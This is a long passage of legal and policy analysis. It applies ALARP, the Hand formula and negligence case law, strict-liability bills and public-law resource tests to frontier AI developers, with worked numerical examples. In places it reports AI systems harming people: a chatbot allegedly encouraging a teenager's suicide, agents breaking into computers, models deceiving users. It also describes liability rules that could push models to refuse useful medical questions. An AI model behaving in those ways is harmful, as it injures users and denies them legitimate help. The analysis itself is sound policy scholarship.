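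The UK Supreme Court returned to the question in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited and others* (2011). Mrs Baker had lost some of her hearing after working for years in a noisy clothing factory. An official code from 1972 recommended a limit of 90 decibels over an eight-hour day, and her exposure had been between 85 and 90. The court ruled three to two for the employers, holding that an average employer could reasonably rely on the code until the late 1980s.

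Lord Mance, who gave the lead judgment, also rejected the lower court's suggestion that an employer must show "at least a substantial disproportion", calling it an "unjustified gloss" on the statute. Lord Kerr, dissenting, said that the disproportion must be gross. Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit* interprets the decision as requiring disproportion, but not gross disproportion. This may overstate what the court decided, since Radov and colleagues note that the point was not a significant issue in the case and that two of the five judges expressed no view on it. ONR's 2025 guide still uses gross disproportion.

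*Baker* also limits how far following good practice protects a well-informed company. Two of the employers understood by early 1983 that noise below the code's limit could damage some workers' hearing. The court allowed them two years to act on this and held that they were potentially liable from 1985, five years earlier than an average employer. An AI developer whose research revealed a danger might also have to act before official guidance covered it.

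The price put on preventing a death is another weak point. HSE's guidance for major hazards uses about £1 million, while Elliott and Appleby quote a transport department figure of £1.5 million. They suggest using about £500,000 in criminal cases, arguing that a conviction should require a more serious lapse than a civil claim. At that price, the £6 million valve costs twelve times its benefit, so the company could refuse it even if it had to spend up to ten times the benefit on safety.

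Their argument for the lower price has a flaw. They derive that price from the rule that prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt but, as they acknowledge, the employer has to prove that it did everything reasonably practicable.

Radov and colleagues use the history of these prices to defend a weaker test. They cite an estimate that the official British value of preventing a death in 2009 was about 60 times the compensation Edwards's widow received, after adjusting for inflation. A cost that looked grossly disproportionate in 1949 might therefore look proportionate today. The comparison is suggestive, but compensation to a widow is different from the value of preventing a death, and nobody knows what value Asquith had in mind.

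In November 2025, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which the British government had set up earlier that year, made a similar complaint about nuclear safety rules. It blamed a culture of risk aversion for costs out of proportion to the safety gained. The government accepted the taskforce's recommendations in principle.

### An AI safeguard with two risk estimates

In an invented example, a developer is considering a $200 million safeguard against a model helping someone cause a disaster that would kill 10,000 people, but analysts disagree about the risk. One team estimates that the safeguard would cut the chance of disaster by 1 in 10,000, and another estimates 1 in 1,000. Preventing a death is worth $13 million, and the regulator applies a factor of ten because the possible harm is so great.

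| | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the chance of disaster | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Deaths prevented on average | 1 | 10 |
| Value of the benefit | $13 million | $130 million |
| Most the developer must spend, at a factor of ten | $130 million | $1.3 billion |
| Is the $200 million safeguard required? | No | Yes |

The two teams agree about the cost, the number of deaths and the value of each life, but reach opposite conclusions. A disagreement of this size is not unusual. HSE warns that estimates of how often industrial accidents will happen may be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and chemical plants have a much longer record than frontier models.

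HSE's guidance suggests how to resolve the disagreement. HSE tells companies to repeat the calculation with different assumptions, especially when they are using it to reject a precaution. In this example, the safeguard stops being required if it cuts the chance of disaster by less than 1 in 6,500, so the developer would need good evidence that the true reduction is below that. If serious harm is plausible and the science is too uncertain to rule out a measure with confidence, HSE takes a precautionary approach and expects the company to adopt measures that appear reasonable. The developer would probably have to buy the safeguard unless it could show why the second team was wrong.

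Better evidence can make the calculation much more reliable, at least for a narrow AI system. In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025), Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, some of whom work at HSE, studied a model that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. It classified 231 of 246 test images correctly, but passed 2 of the 64 cracked welds as sound. They compared three methods: a human inspector at £350 an image, the model alone, and a combination in which the inspector checked only the images the model had flagged for the most serious defects. The best choice depended on what share of the welds were defective. If cracks were the only defect, the combination was preferable when more than 87.2% of the welds were sound.

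The weld study makes some generous assumptions, such as that the inspector never makes a mistake. But its model had only four possible answers, and the testers knew which was correct, so they could count its errors. A frontier model can produce almost any text or code, and some users will try to defeat its safeguards, so a developer cannot count the model's errors in the same way.

### Harm without a known limit

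The calculation is harder if the worst outcome is human extinction. Feakins and colleagues, who study safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), note that risk assessors normally combine a harm's probability with its severity. If a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, they write, its severity "would appear to be infinite". They say ALARP eases this problem because whoever is responsible for the risk might still deploy the system once further reductions would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

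The ALARP calculation does not work if the harm is infinite, because any reduction in its probability has infinite value and no finite cost can be disproportionate to it. ALARP would then require every precaution that had any effect, including never deploying the model.

ALARP can help only if the developer gives the harm a finite value or relies on qualitative judgement. Even a finite value produces extreme results. Eight billion deaths at $13 million each come to about $100 quadrillion, without counting future generations. A safeguard that cut the chance of extinction by one in a billion would prevent eight deaths on average. If the developer must spend up to ten times the value of the harm prevented, it would have to spend up to about $1 billion on that safeguard, even though no test can detect such a small change in the risk.

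A better argument for their view is that under ALARP people judge particular precautions, which they can often compare without agreeing on the total risk. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned about dangerous weapons from its training data. They think there is too much of this material for a developer to remove it all, so the developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, then trains it further to catch some of what the first round missed. At each step the developer records what it did and what risk remains. An inspector could then ask why it hadn't filtered out the most dangerous documents, even if it couldn't have removed every dangerous one.

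They also let the "owner" of the remaining risk decide whether to accept it, and for a frontier model the owner would usually be the developer. Under British law, the company makes that decision first, but a regulator can challenge it and a court can overrule it.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer doubt that developers know enough to make such judgements. Their essay, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI. They point out that bridge engineers know roughly how bad a failure could be, since it may kill many people but will not kill a billion, while frontier developers don't know this about their systems. They reviewed five companies' safety frameworks, the latest from March 2025, and found that none stated how much remaining risk was acceptable or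 described a process for estimating it.

They object partly because a company can guard against every danger it has identified and still miss the one that matters. Testing doesn't solve this, because it can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. ALARP offers limited help, since the legal duty covers only reasonably foreseeable risks. It would not cover a danger that nobody had imagined, though developers could hardly call a loss of control unforeseeable when, as Collman and colleagues note, leading companies discuss scenarios as extreme as human extinction.

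Collman and colleagues want developers to publish numerical estimates of the total risk, including an allowance for unknown dangers, even if some of the numbers are guesses. They predict that the estimates would not justify continuing. Publishing a guess would at least let outsiders criticise it and see whether it changed. The guess could still be wrong, and the example of the $200 million safeguard shows how much can depend on it.

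### Would a fixed limit be better?

Koessler and colleagues consider a more direct approach, in which a regulator or company sets a risk threshold, a limit on how likely a given harm may be. For instance, a new model might be allowed to add no more than a certain number of percentage points to the chance of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage. Because the company must know the limit before it estimates the risk, it can't later call whatever risk it found acceptable. Using the same limit for different dangers can also stop a company from spending heavily on one while neglecting another that is just as serious.

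Unlike ALARP, a fixed limit can stop an activity whose risk is too high even when reducing it further isn't reasonably practicable. But applying the limit still requires an estimate of the risk. If the limit were a 1-in-5,000 chance of disaster, a team that estimated 1 in 10,000 would allow the release and a team that estimated 1 in 1,000 would forbid it. A strict limit also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors, or asking different people to estimate each step of an attack so that no one can easily influence the overall estimate.

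Choosing the limit is difficult too. They cite a survey of different industries and countries in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, a 100,000-fold difference. They think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set the limit, because the public bears much of the risk.

For now, they recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without dictating them. A developer would use the thresholds to help decide which model abilities should trigger extra safeguards, then rely mainly on tests for those abilities. They also describe an approach common in other industries, which combines a fixed upper limit on risk with a duty to reduce risks under that limit as far as reasonably practicable. This seems better than either rule alone. The limit would prevent a company from using high costs to excuse an enormous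 risk, and the duty would prevent it from ignoring a useful precaution just because it was already under the limit.

Neither rule can settle a close case when the estimates are poor, but many precautions are not close cases. Suppose the developer in the earlier example could also disconnect its test computers from the internet for $50,000. At the same value of life and the same factor of ten, ALARP would require this even if it cut the chance of the disaster by only 1 in 26 million. The developer would have no excuse for leaving the computers connected, even if the two teams still disagreed about the $200 million safeguard.

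## How does negligence law weigh the cost of a precaution?

American negligence law can excuse a developer from a precaution that ALARP would require, because it doesn't require anyone to spend more on a precaution than it is worth. A developer breaches its duty only if it takes less than reasonable care, and a reasonable person considers cost. A driver who keeps to a sensible speed isn't careless, even though driving everywhere at walking pace would prevent many deaths.

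*Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) explains that if courts applied this standard to people who build models, they would expect even an unpaid hobbyist to know the techniques that any prudent developer knows, just as they hold a newly licensed teenager to the same standard as a racing driver. They would not expect anyone to use new research that few people have tried in practice. A jury usually decides what was reasonable, and the claimant has to convince it that the defendant was more likely than not careless.

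### The Hand formula

The best-known account of how cost affects the duty of care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, about a sunken barge. On 4 January 1944, the *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier, loaded with flour, with five other barges tied outside it. Two men from a tug adjusted its ropes badly, and all six barges drifted away. A tanker's propeller then made a hole in the *Anna C*. Tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat if anyone had noticed the leak, but the bargee, who was supposed to look after the barge, had left 21 hours earlier.

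The court had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless too, which would reduce the damages it could recover. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break loose (P), the loss if it does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits the precautions is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L. Suppose a loose barge would do $100,000 of damage, and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of this on any given day. The expected loss is $100 a day, so the owner should hire a watchman who could prevent it if he charges $80 a day, but needn't if he charges $150.

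Hand did no such arithmetic himself. He reasoned that an accident was more likely in a crowded wartime harbour, where workers were constantly moving barges in a hurry. He also accepted that a bargee must go ashore sometimes. The court held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, unless the bargee had a good excuse for being away. This bargee's excuse was false, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

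The formula, like Asquith's computation in the coal-mine case, is mostly a way of organising a judgement. Jurors may never hear of it. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) quotes California's standard instruction, which just tells jurors to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted.

### The $200 million safeguard again

In the earlier example, two teams disagreed about how far a $200 million safeguard would cut the chance of a disaster killing 10,000 people. At $13 million a life, L is $130 billion. P has to be the reduction in the chance of disaster, because the safeguard would not remove the whole risk. The benefit is therefore $13 million on the first team's estimate of 1 in 10,000, and $130 million on the second team's estimate of 1 in 1,000. Both figures are below $200 million, so under the formula the developer could refuse the safeguard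 whichever team was right. Under ALARP, with a factor of ten, it would have to buy the safeguard if the second team was right.

The Hand formula requires the safeguard only if it cuts the chance of disaster by more than 1 in 650, whereas the ALARP threshold is 1 in 6,500. But L includes every kind of loss that the law compensates. If the disaster would also cause more than $70 billion in property damage, then under the second team's estimate the Hand formula would require the safeguard too.

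The burden of proof also differs between British workplace safety law and negligence law. A British employer has to justify not taking further precautions, so unresolved doubt about the risk counts against it. In a negligence case the same doubt helps the developer, because a jury that cannot choose between two estimates of the risk should find that the claimant has not proved a breach.

The two standards still give the same result for cheap precautions. The developer in the example could disconnect its test computers from the internet for $50,000. The Hand formula would require this if disconnecting them cut the chance of the disaster by more than 1 in 2.6 million.

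### When a whole industry is careless

A developer might argue that its rivals don't use the safeguard either. Hand (1932) rejected a similar defence in *The T.J. Hooper*. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank the last barge in each line. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day, and four other tows had taken shelter after hearing one. The masters of the two tugs did not hear the forecasts because their private radios were not working and the tug company had not supplied radios.

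Hand held the tug company partly responsible, along with the owner of the barges, which were in poor condition. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable practice, but wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and that the courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

Hand found no custom at all in the case, since some tugs had radios and others did not, and he sided with the companies that thought radios necessary. Lawyers still often cite the case as one in which a court overruled an industry's custom. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes going without a radio as common practice at the time.

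That narrower ground may be more useful against AI developers, whose practices also differ. If one company isolated its test machines from the internet, a court could find a rival careless for not doing so, whereas British inspectors would normally wait for their regulator to recognise the measure as good practice. However, Hand stressed that a radio was cheap, reasonably reliable and already available, which a claimant could not say of an expensive safeguard that one laboratory was still testing.

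Choi suggests that courts might instead treat AI developers like doctors and lawyers, who usually avoid liability by following an established custom of their profession, even a minority one. He thinks this is arguably a better fit while methods are changing quickly and experts disagree, and it would still make developers liable for obviously unacceptable practices. But a few competing companies would set the custom for frontier AI, and each has a commercial reason to keep testing short, so Hand's approach seems safer for the public.

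Courts also need something to compare a developer with. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, could already serve as legal evidence of reasonable practice. Choi is less hopeful about that framework because it lists broad principles, such as safety and fairness, and leaves people to judge which measurements and limits to use.

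### Can a defendant plead its own limited means?

A defendant generally can't escape liability by showing it was short of money. B measures what a precaution costs, not how easily the defendant can afford it, so a tug company close to bankruptcy would still have needed radios. Courts in the English tradition make an exception for people who have had a danger thrust on them.

In *Goldman v Hargrave* (1966), lightning set fire to a tree on Goldman's land in Western Australia. According to e-lawresources' summary of the case for law students, he had the tree cut down and sawn up but never doused the smouldering wood. Hot weather revived the fire a few days later, and it spread to neighbouring property. The Privy Council, a London court that then heard appeals from Australia, said it would be unjust to demand "an excessive expenditure of money" from someone who had not sought the danger. Such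 a person had to do only what was reasonable in his individual circumstances. Goldman still lost, because putting water on the wood would have taken little effort.

The English Court of Appeal took the same approach in *Leakey v National Trust* (1980), where soil was sliding from a natural mound in Somerset onto the houses below. The judges said an owner with little money might sometimes do enough by letting the neighbours carry out the work on the owner's land.

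Neither case helps a frontier developer, which chooses to train its model and expects to profit from it. The exception might help a small college that discovered a stolen copy of the model on its servers. The college would have to do what it reasonably could, such as disconnecting the server and calling the police. The developer could not excuse poor security at its own data centre by saying it had spent its money on chips.

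### Benefits to outsiders

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues that negligence suits frontier models better than more specialised rules do, because the models have so many uses and can cause harm in so many ways. For example, thieves might steal a badly guarded model, or an unreleased model might damage another company's computers. The duty of reasonable care covers both cases, which American product liability law excludes because it applies only to products that a company has sold or distributed.

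He also thinks that negligence law deals better with benefits to outsiders, meaning gains to people other than the developer for which the developer isn't paid. Suppose a medical model would earn its developer $50 million and give patients $500 million worth of better health beyond what they pay. It would also cause $100 million of harm through mistakes that no reasonable precaution could prevent. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $50 million by releasing the model and probably wouldn't release it, although society would be $450 million better off with it. Under negligence law the developer could release the model, but the injured patients would receive nothing.

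The same incentives affect how a developer trains a model to answer particular questions. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a question about safe doses of a common medicine. A developer that had to pay whenever someone misused the answer might train its model to refuse far too often, leaving many other people without useful advice.

Supporters of making developers pay for all harm reply that governments could subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan objects that a general grant would not change what the developer stands to lose from a particular chatbot answer, and that a subsidy for each useful answer would be almost impossible to run. This seems right, at least for everyday uses.

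Counting outside benefits makes negligence law more lenient than ALARP, under which Britain's nuclear regulator refuses to consider them. A developer could abuse this by claiming that almost any precaution would delay a cure for cancer. A court could prevent most of the abuse by counting only what the public would have lost if the developer had taken the precaution. For a month of extra testing, that would be the harm from receiving the model's benefits a month late, not the full value of those benefits.

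### When a malfunction is evidence of carelessness

An injured person may know that a model behaved terribly without knowing what its developer did wrong. Normally a judge will not let a negligence claim reach the jury without some evidence of carelessness. Under Ramakrishnan's proposed "behavioral malfunction doctrine", proof that the model had clearly malfunctioned would be enough evidence. The jury could then find the developer careless, but would not have to. In a stronger version he also describes, the developer would lose unless it persuaded the jury that it had taken reasonable care.

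The idea extends the old rule of *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself", which lets a jury infer carelessness from an accident that rarely happens without it. If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window, the person it hits doesn't need to find out who dropped it. Ramakrishnan proposes two main definitions of a malfunction. The model might do something that would be a crime or a serious deliberate wrong if a person did it, or it might violate a clear expectation of safety. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to kill himself would be malfunctioning under either definition.

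The doctrine would also make claimants less dependent on expert witnesses. Ramakrishnan points out that many outside specialists used to work for the frontier developers, may still own shares in them, or need their permission to test new models. These specialists may be reluctant to testify against the developers.

One objection is that making claims easier would give claimants less reason to uncover what happened inside the company. Ramakrishnan doubts this, because evidence of serious wrongdoing can still increase the damages. He cites the lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself. His family alleges that OpenAI's chatbot encouraged him. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to release the model before a Google product, and that its chief executive overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI replies that it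 tested the model thoroughly and took reasonable steps. If the allegations are true, the missing precaution was mainly more time for testing, and a jury could weigh the cost of a later release against the danger to vulnerable users.

The doctrine would be less help to people harmed by a stolen model. If the model did exactly what the thieves asked, the victims might struggle to show a malfunction and would need evidence that the developer's security was poor. Negligence law also seldom compensates people for purely financial loss or emotional distress, so a customer defrauded by an AI sales agent might have no claim even against a careless developer. Ramakrishnan would extend the duty of care to some of these cases.

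Claimants must also show that proper care would have prevented their injury. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours stricter rules, thinks many claims will fail this test because nobody can trace how another month of testing would have changed a model's behaviour. Ramakrishnan replies that American courts often relax the requirement. In 1998, for instance, a federal appeals court held that a jury may find causation if a careless act raised the chance of a particular kind of accident and such an accident then happened. He admits that this version of the rule may be unusually generous to claimants.

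### Should developers pay even if they were careful?

Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. The law already holds people strictly liable for harm from either activity, however careful they were, and Weil wants the same rule for frontier developers.

Weil's main argument, in a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, is that negligence cases are about precautions the defendant failed to take. If a model causes harm that current science can neither predict nor prevent, he argues, a court cannot identify a reasonable precaution the developer missed, so the developer is not held liable.

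Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. In a 1951 English case about a cricket ball that hit a passer-by, Lord Reid said that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there. Pennsylvania's highest court has likewise held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to prevent.

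He is right that releasing a model can be negligent, but proving it could be hard. The jury would have to compare the model's total risk with its total benefit, and experts disagree widely about both. Under strict liability, the developer has to make that comparison before the release and pay if it underestimated the risk. Choi adds that strict liability makes companies use what they know about reducing harm, but if they don't know how to reduce it at reasonable cost, it only penalises them. People who think AI is not ready for release may be content with that.

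The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is a model bill that would impose strict liability on frontier developers in any American state that adopted it. It covers events that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, cause more than $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure. Businesses that only use or resell a model would not be liable. A developer that published its model's weights would be strictly liable for the next five years for foreseeable catastrophes involving any copy.

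The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a short explanation of the bill, argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when only a few companies have access to the evidence. The malfunction doctrine would partly address this problem, but it would not help victims of a stolen model or of a developer's poor security.

Ramakrishnan has several objections to strict liability, and the bill avoids some of them. He expects courts to resist calling AI development "abnormally dangerous", since they usually reserve that label for uncommon activities and seldom apply it to companies that sell dangerous things for others to use. The bill would settle that question by statute. He also doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between abnormally dangerous abilities and ordinary ones, such as finding flaws in software. The bill relies mainly on how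 much harm occurred, which is easier to establish.

His objection about outside benefits is harder to avoid. The bill counts deaths toward its limit of 100 even if one developer's models cause them separately over twelve months. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might reach that total through many unrelated, ordinary mistakes about medicines. Its developer would then have the same reason as before to make it refuse to answer useful medical questions. Counting only deaths from a single event would solve most of this problem.

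Under strict liability, a developer would be liable for attacks its model enabled but get no credit for attacks it prevented. Suppose a developer publishes a model that finds flaws in software, and hospitals use it to repair far more flaws than criminals exploit. The developer would be liable if one of the criminals caused a catastrophe. That may be fair to the victims, but it could discourage a release that makes most people safer.

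### A catastrophe the developer cannot pay for

Damages deter a company much less when a catastrophe would cost more than the company owns, and Ramakrishnan argues that this weakens strict liability more than negligence. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets choosing among three levels of safety for a model that might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The first three rows of the table are his figures, and the others are calculated from them.

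| | Basic | Advanced | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the safety measures | $10 million | $50 million | $200 million |
| Remaining chance of catastrophe | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Developer's assets | $5 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Expected harm to the public | $2 billion | $1 billion | $200 million |
| Developer's expected loss under strict liability | $50 million | $25 million | $5 million |
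| Developer's total expected cost | $60 million | $75 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability, a developer that cared only about money would choose the basic measures, because they have the lowest total cost. Under negligence law, it would pay no damages if a court accepted the advanced measures as reasonable care. The developer could then spend $50 million on the advanced measures, which is less than the $60 million total cost of the basic ones.

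But the Hand formula requires the comprehensive measures, because they cost $150 million more than the advanced ones and prevent another $800 million of expected harm. If the court required them, the developer would have to spend $200 million to escape liability, and it would save money by taking only the basic precautions and risking bankruptcy. So in this example, negligence law improves the developer's incentives only if the court requires less care than the formula does.

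Ramakrishnan sees negligence law as only part of the solution. Like van der Merwe and colleagues, he wants safety rules that apply before anyone is hurt, and he would give independent experts or officials the power to check developers' work. He adds that the threat of lawsuits may discourage developers from investigating their own models.

Supporters of strict liability have their own remedies for insolvency. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, covers Weil's proposal to let people sue over disasters that were "nearly catastrophic". Suppose a model disables a hospital's computers, doing $10 million of damage, and the evidence shows that the same fault had a 1% chance of causing the $200 billion catastrophe. A court could apply his idea by adding 1% of $200 billion, or $2 billion, to the award. The developer could pay that amount, and the prospect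 of such awards would give it a reason to prevent the larger disaster. This would work only if a smaller accident happened first, and the court would again have to estimate a very uncertain probability.

Legislators could also make developers buy insurance. This would compensate victims and give insurers a reason to inspect safety measures before covering a model. The Future of Life Institute's bill contains no such requirement. American law does something similar for nuclear power, but Kierans and colleagues note that it caps the industry's liability at the maximum amount of insurance available. Victims can expect quick payment up to the cap, but a severe enough accident would cause more damage than the insurance covers.

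## Do tests made for governments fit companies that create the risk?

Courts and regulators developed ALARP and the law of negligence largely for businesses, so both can apply to a frontier developer with little change. The European and South African tests were developed for public authorities, but a developer might still want to use them. It could defend releasing a model with a known weakness by arguing, as a police chief would, that it had limited staff and divided them as sensibly as it could, with forty safety researchers to study a dozen serious dangers. Judges have often accepted this defence from governments. It is weaker for a company, mainly because a company can usually avoid the shortage by delaying the release.

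### Who made the danger?

Governments often face dangers they did not create. The London police did not make Paget-Lewis violent, and Russia did not cause the mudslides at Tyrnauz. A frontier developer, by contrast, trains the model, decides which abilities to aim for and chooses who may use it. If its agents break into another company's computers while doing a task, there may be no outside attacker to share the blame.

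This difference doesn't rule out the comparison, because governments create dangers too, and judges are stricter with them when they do. In *Öneryıldız*, the court held it against the authorities that they had set up the rubbish tip themselves.

Developers can reply that they are more like the police in *Osman*, because many of the disasters people fear would need a criminal to misuse the model, but the Finnish school shooting case *Kotilainen* is a closer match. The police there had no sign of an immediate risk to life, yet the European Court of Human Rights expected special diligence from them because they controlled the student's access to a gun. A developer controls access to its model in much the same way, at least until someone steals the weights or the company publishes them.

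### Could the developer just stop?

A government can't stop governing when it is short of resources. Closing an understaffed police force would leave everyone less safe, so judges ask the government to do what it can with the officers it has. A developer short of resources can delay a model, limit it to a few customers or never build it.

Some developers accept in their own policies that they may have to stop development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) finds conditions for halting development in eight of twelve published frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), if a model reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous ability, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

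Developers have also paused training and releases. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. One reason was early evidence that its Astra model might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks, which the company confirmed two weeks later in *Path to Astra*. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

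These pauses were partial. OpenAI kept some Astra training going under stricter controls, and each company decided for itself what to pause. Still, the pauses make it hard to compare a shortage of time with a shortage of dialysis machines. Suppose a developer needs four months to test a model properly but has only six weeks before launch. The engineers really are short of time, but only because the company chose the launch date. The company should not be able to use its own deadline to justify inadequate testing, just as Johannesburg, in *Blue Moonlight*, could not rely on its own failure to budget for a need it should have foreseen.

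Stopping can also hurt the public. One of the South African appeal judges worried that costly security demands would close Cape Town's railway and strand the passengers. A developer could make a similar argument about a model that hospitals use every night to schedule staff. The argument is much weaker for a model that nobody has used yet, because a delay only makes the public wait longer for its benefits.

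### Who goes without?

When the hospital in Durban turned Soobramoney away, it could have treated him only by taking treatment from other patients who also needed it to live. Judges are reluctant to overturn such choices, because helping one person leaves someone with an equally good claim worse off.

A developer's main choice is between safety and growth. A developer with 100,000 chips that uses 4,000 of them for safety work could double that number by taking about 4% of the chips that now train new models and serve customers. Customers might wait slightly longer and shareholders might earn slightly less, but neither group has a right to faster growth that compares with a stranger's right to life. The size of the safety budget therefore deserves close scrutiny. A court following *Rail Commuters* would compare the alleged shortage with the whole company's resources.

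The comparison with governments works much better for how a developer divides its safety budget. Forty researchers can't fully investigate biological weapons, cyberattacks and the model's tendency to deceive people all at once. Moving ten of them to one danger leaves the others less well studied, and any of these dangers could kill people. A court has as much reason to leave that division to the developer as it has to leave patrol schedules to a police chief.

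Developers can answer that safety depends on growth, because a company with no revenue can't employ safety researchers and some dangers may appear only in larger models. This is a fair argument, but outsiders can check it. If a company's revenue triples and its safety work barely expands, little of the new revenue is paying for safety.

### What governments and developers share

Like a government, a developer must choose its precautions before it knows which danger will occur. A developer that concentrated on guarding against biological weapons and then suffered a cyberattack may have made a reasonable choice that turned out badly. The European Court refuses to impose impossible burdens on governments partly because human conduct is unpredictable, and the behaviour of a new AI model is not much easier to predict.

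Like governments, AI developers tend to know more than the judge. A hospital's doctors understand kidney failure, and a developer's engineers understand its model better than almost anyone outside the company. That expertise is a good reason to let developers choose between two ways of making a model refuse dangerous requests, but a poor reason to let them decide how much danger other people must accept, because that is partly a moral and political question.

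Governments also have latitude on such questions because voters can remove them. Most people whom an AI accident could hurt have no vote on who runs the company. Some developers have added internal checks, such as the safety committee on OpenAI's board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. These may restrain executives, but the public doesn't choose their members. California's elected legislators considered stricter rules and still let companies write their own frameworks, which gives the frameworks some democratic support. But the legislators also left negligence claims intact, so they did not make the companies the final judges of reasonable care.

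Many developers also claim a public purpose. OpenAI describes its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, "benefits all of humanity". Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he entered the field hoping to speed up the search for medical treatments. A court could take such benefits seriously, but a company that wants credit for serving the public should also expect to explain itself as a public body would. Anthropic has accepted part of this in its policy, which requires regular risk reports explaining whether, and why, the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.

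### A duty to protect or a duty not to endanger?

A developer's main duty may be negative rather than positive. A driver has a negative duty not to run people over, and obeys it by braking. Likewise, a company might have to test its model, guard the weights and watch its agents to avoid endangering people while it pursues its own business.

Whether a developer's duty is classed as negative matters when money is short. A haulage firm that can't afford working brakes must keep its lorries off the road, and no judge would ask whether it had divided its small repair budget sensibly. If the developer's duty is negative, a company that can't afford adequate safeguards must likewise keep its model off the market. Classing the duty as negative doesn't settle which safeguards are adequate, however, so the developer still needs a standard such as ALARP or reasonable care to decide when it can stop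 adding precautions.

A developer still has some positive duties, which require it to act. Once thieves have copied a model, the developer can't protect anyone by doing nothing. It has to warn likely victims, help the police and perhaps give defenders better tools. A shortage of staff is a more persuasive excuse here because the developer can't safely wait until it has more. But the developer created the danger, whereas in *Goldman* lightning set the landowner's tree on fire.

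The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, make a similar distinction between the roles of states and companies. States have a duty to protect people from abuses by others, including businesses. Companies have a responsibility to "respect" human rights, meaning they should avoid harming people's rights and deal with any harm they are involved in. The principles are not a treaty and create no new legal liability.

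What a company should do depends on its part in the harm. A company that causes or contributes to harm should stop or prevent its part. If its product is only linked to the harm through a customer or supplier, it should use whatever influence it has to prevent or reduce the harm. A developer whose agent broke into a hospital's computers would have caused the harm. A developer that sold criminals access to a badly guarded model would probably have contributed to their attack. If a customer was reckless in building a product on a carefully guarded model, the developer might only be linked to the resulting harm.

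The principles apply to companies of every size, although a small firm may use simpler procedures. Under them, a company that can't deal with every problem at once should start with the most severe harms and those that delay would make irreparable. Scarce resources therefore affect the order of the work, as they do under ALARP, but the company must still do all of it. The official commentary adds that good works do not offset a failure to respect rights. A developer following the principles therefore couldn't excuse a neglected safeguard by pointing to future cures, although a jury in a negligence case might give those cures some weight.

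### Is competition a kind of scarcity?

A developer that is told it should wait can reply that its rivals won't. Suppose two developers each need three more months to test a model. If both wait, they keep their customers, but if only one waits, it loses $2 billion in sales to the other. Each can truthfully say that waiting alone would be very expensive, even though waiting together would cost little. The patients in Durban could not have solved their shortage this way, because no agreement among them would have produced another dialysis machine.

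Commercial pressure of this kind is a weak excuse in law. Under ALARP, the developer could count the $2 billion as a cost but would still have to wait if the danger was large enough. In negligence law, Hand refused to let the tug companies set their own standard of care. A haulage firm must likewise check its brakes even if it might lose business to competitors that skip the checks.

Frontier developers also argue that the public would be less safe if a careful company fell behind careless ones. This argument has little to do with profit, and it has shaped what they promise to do when a rival moves first.

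### What developers promise if a rival moves first

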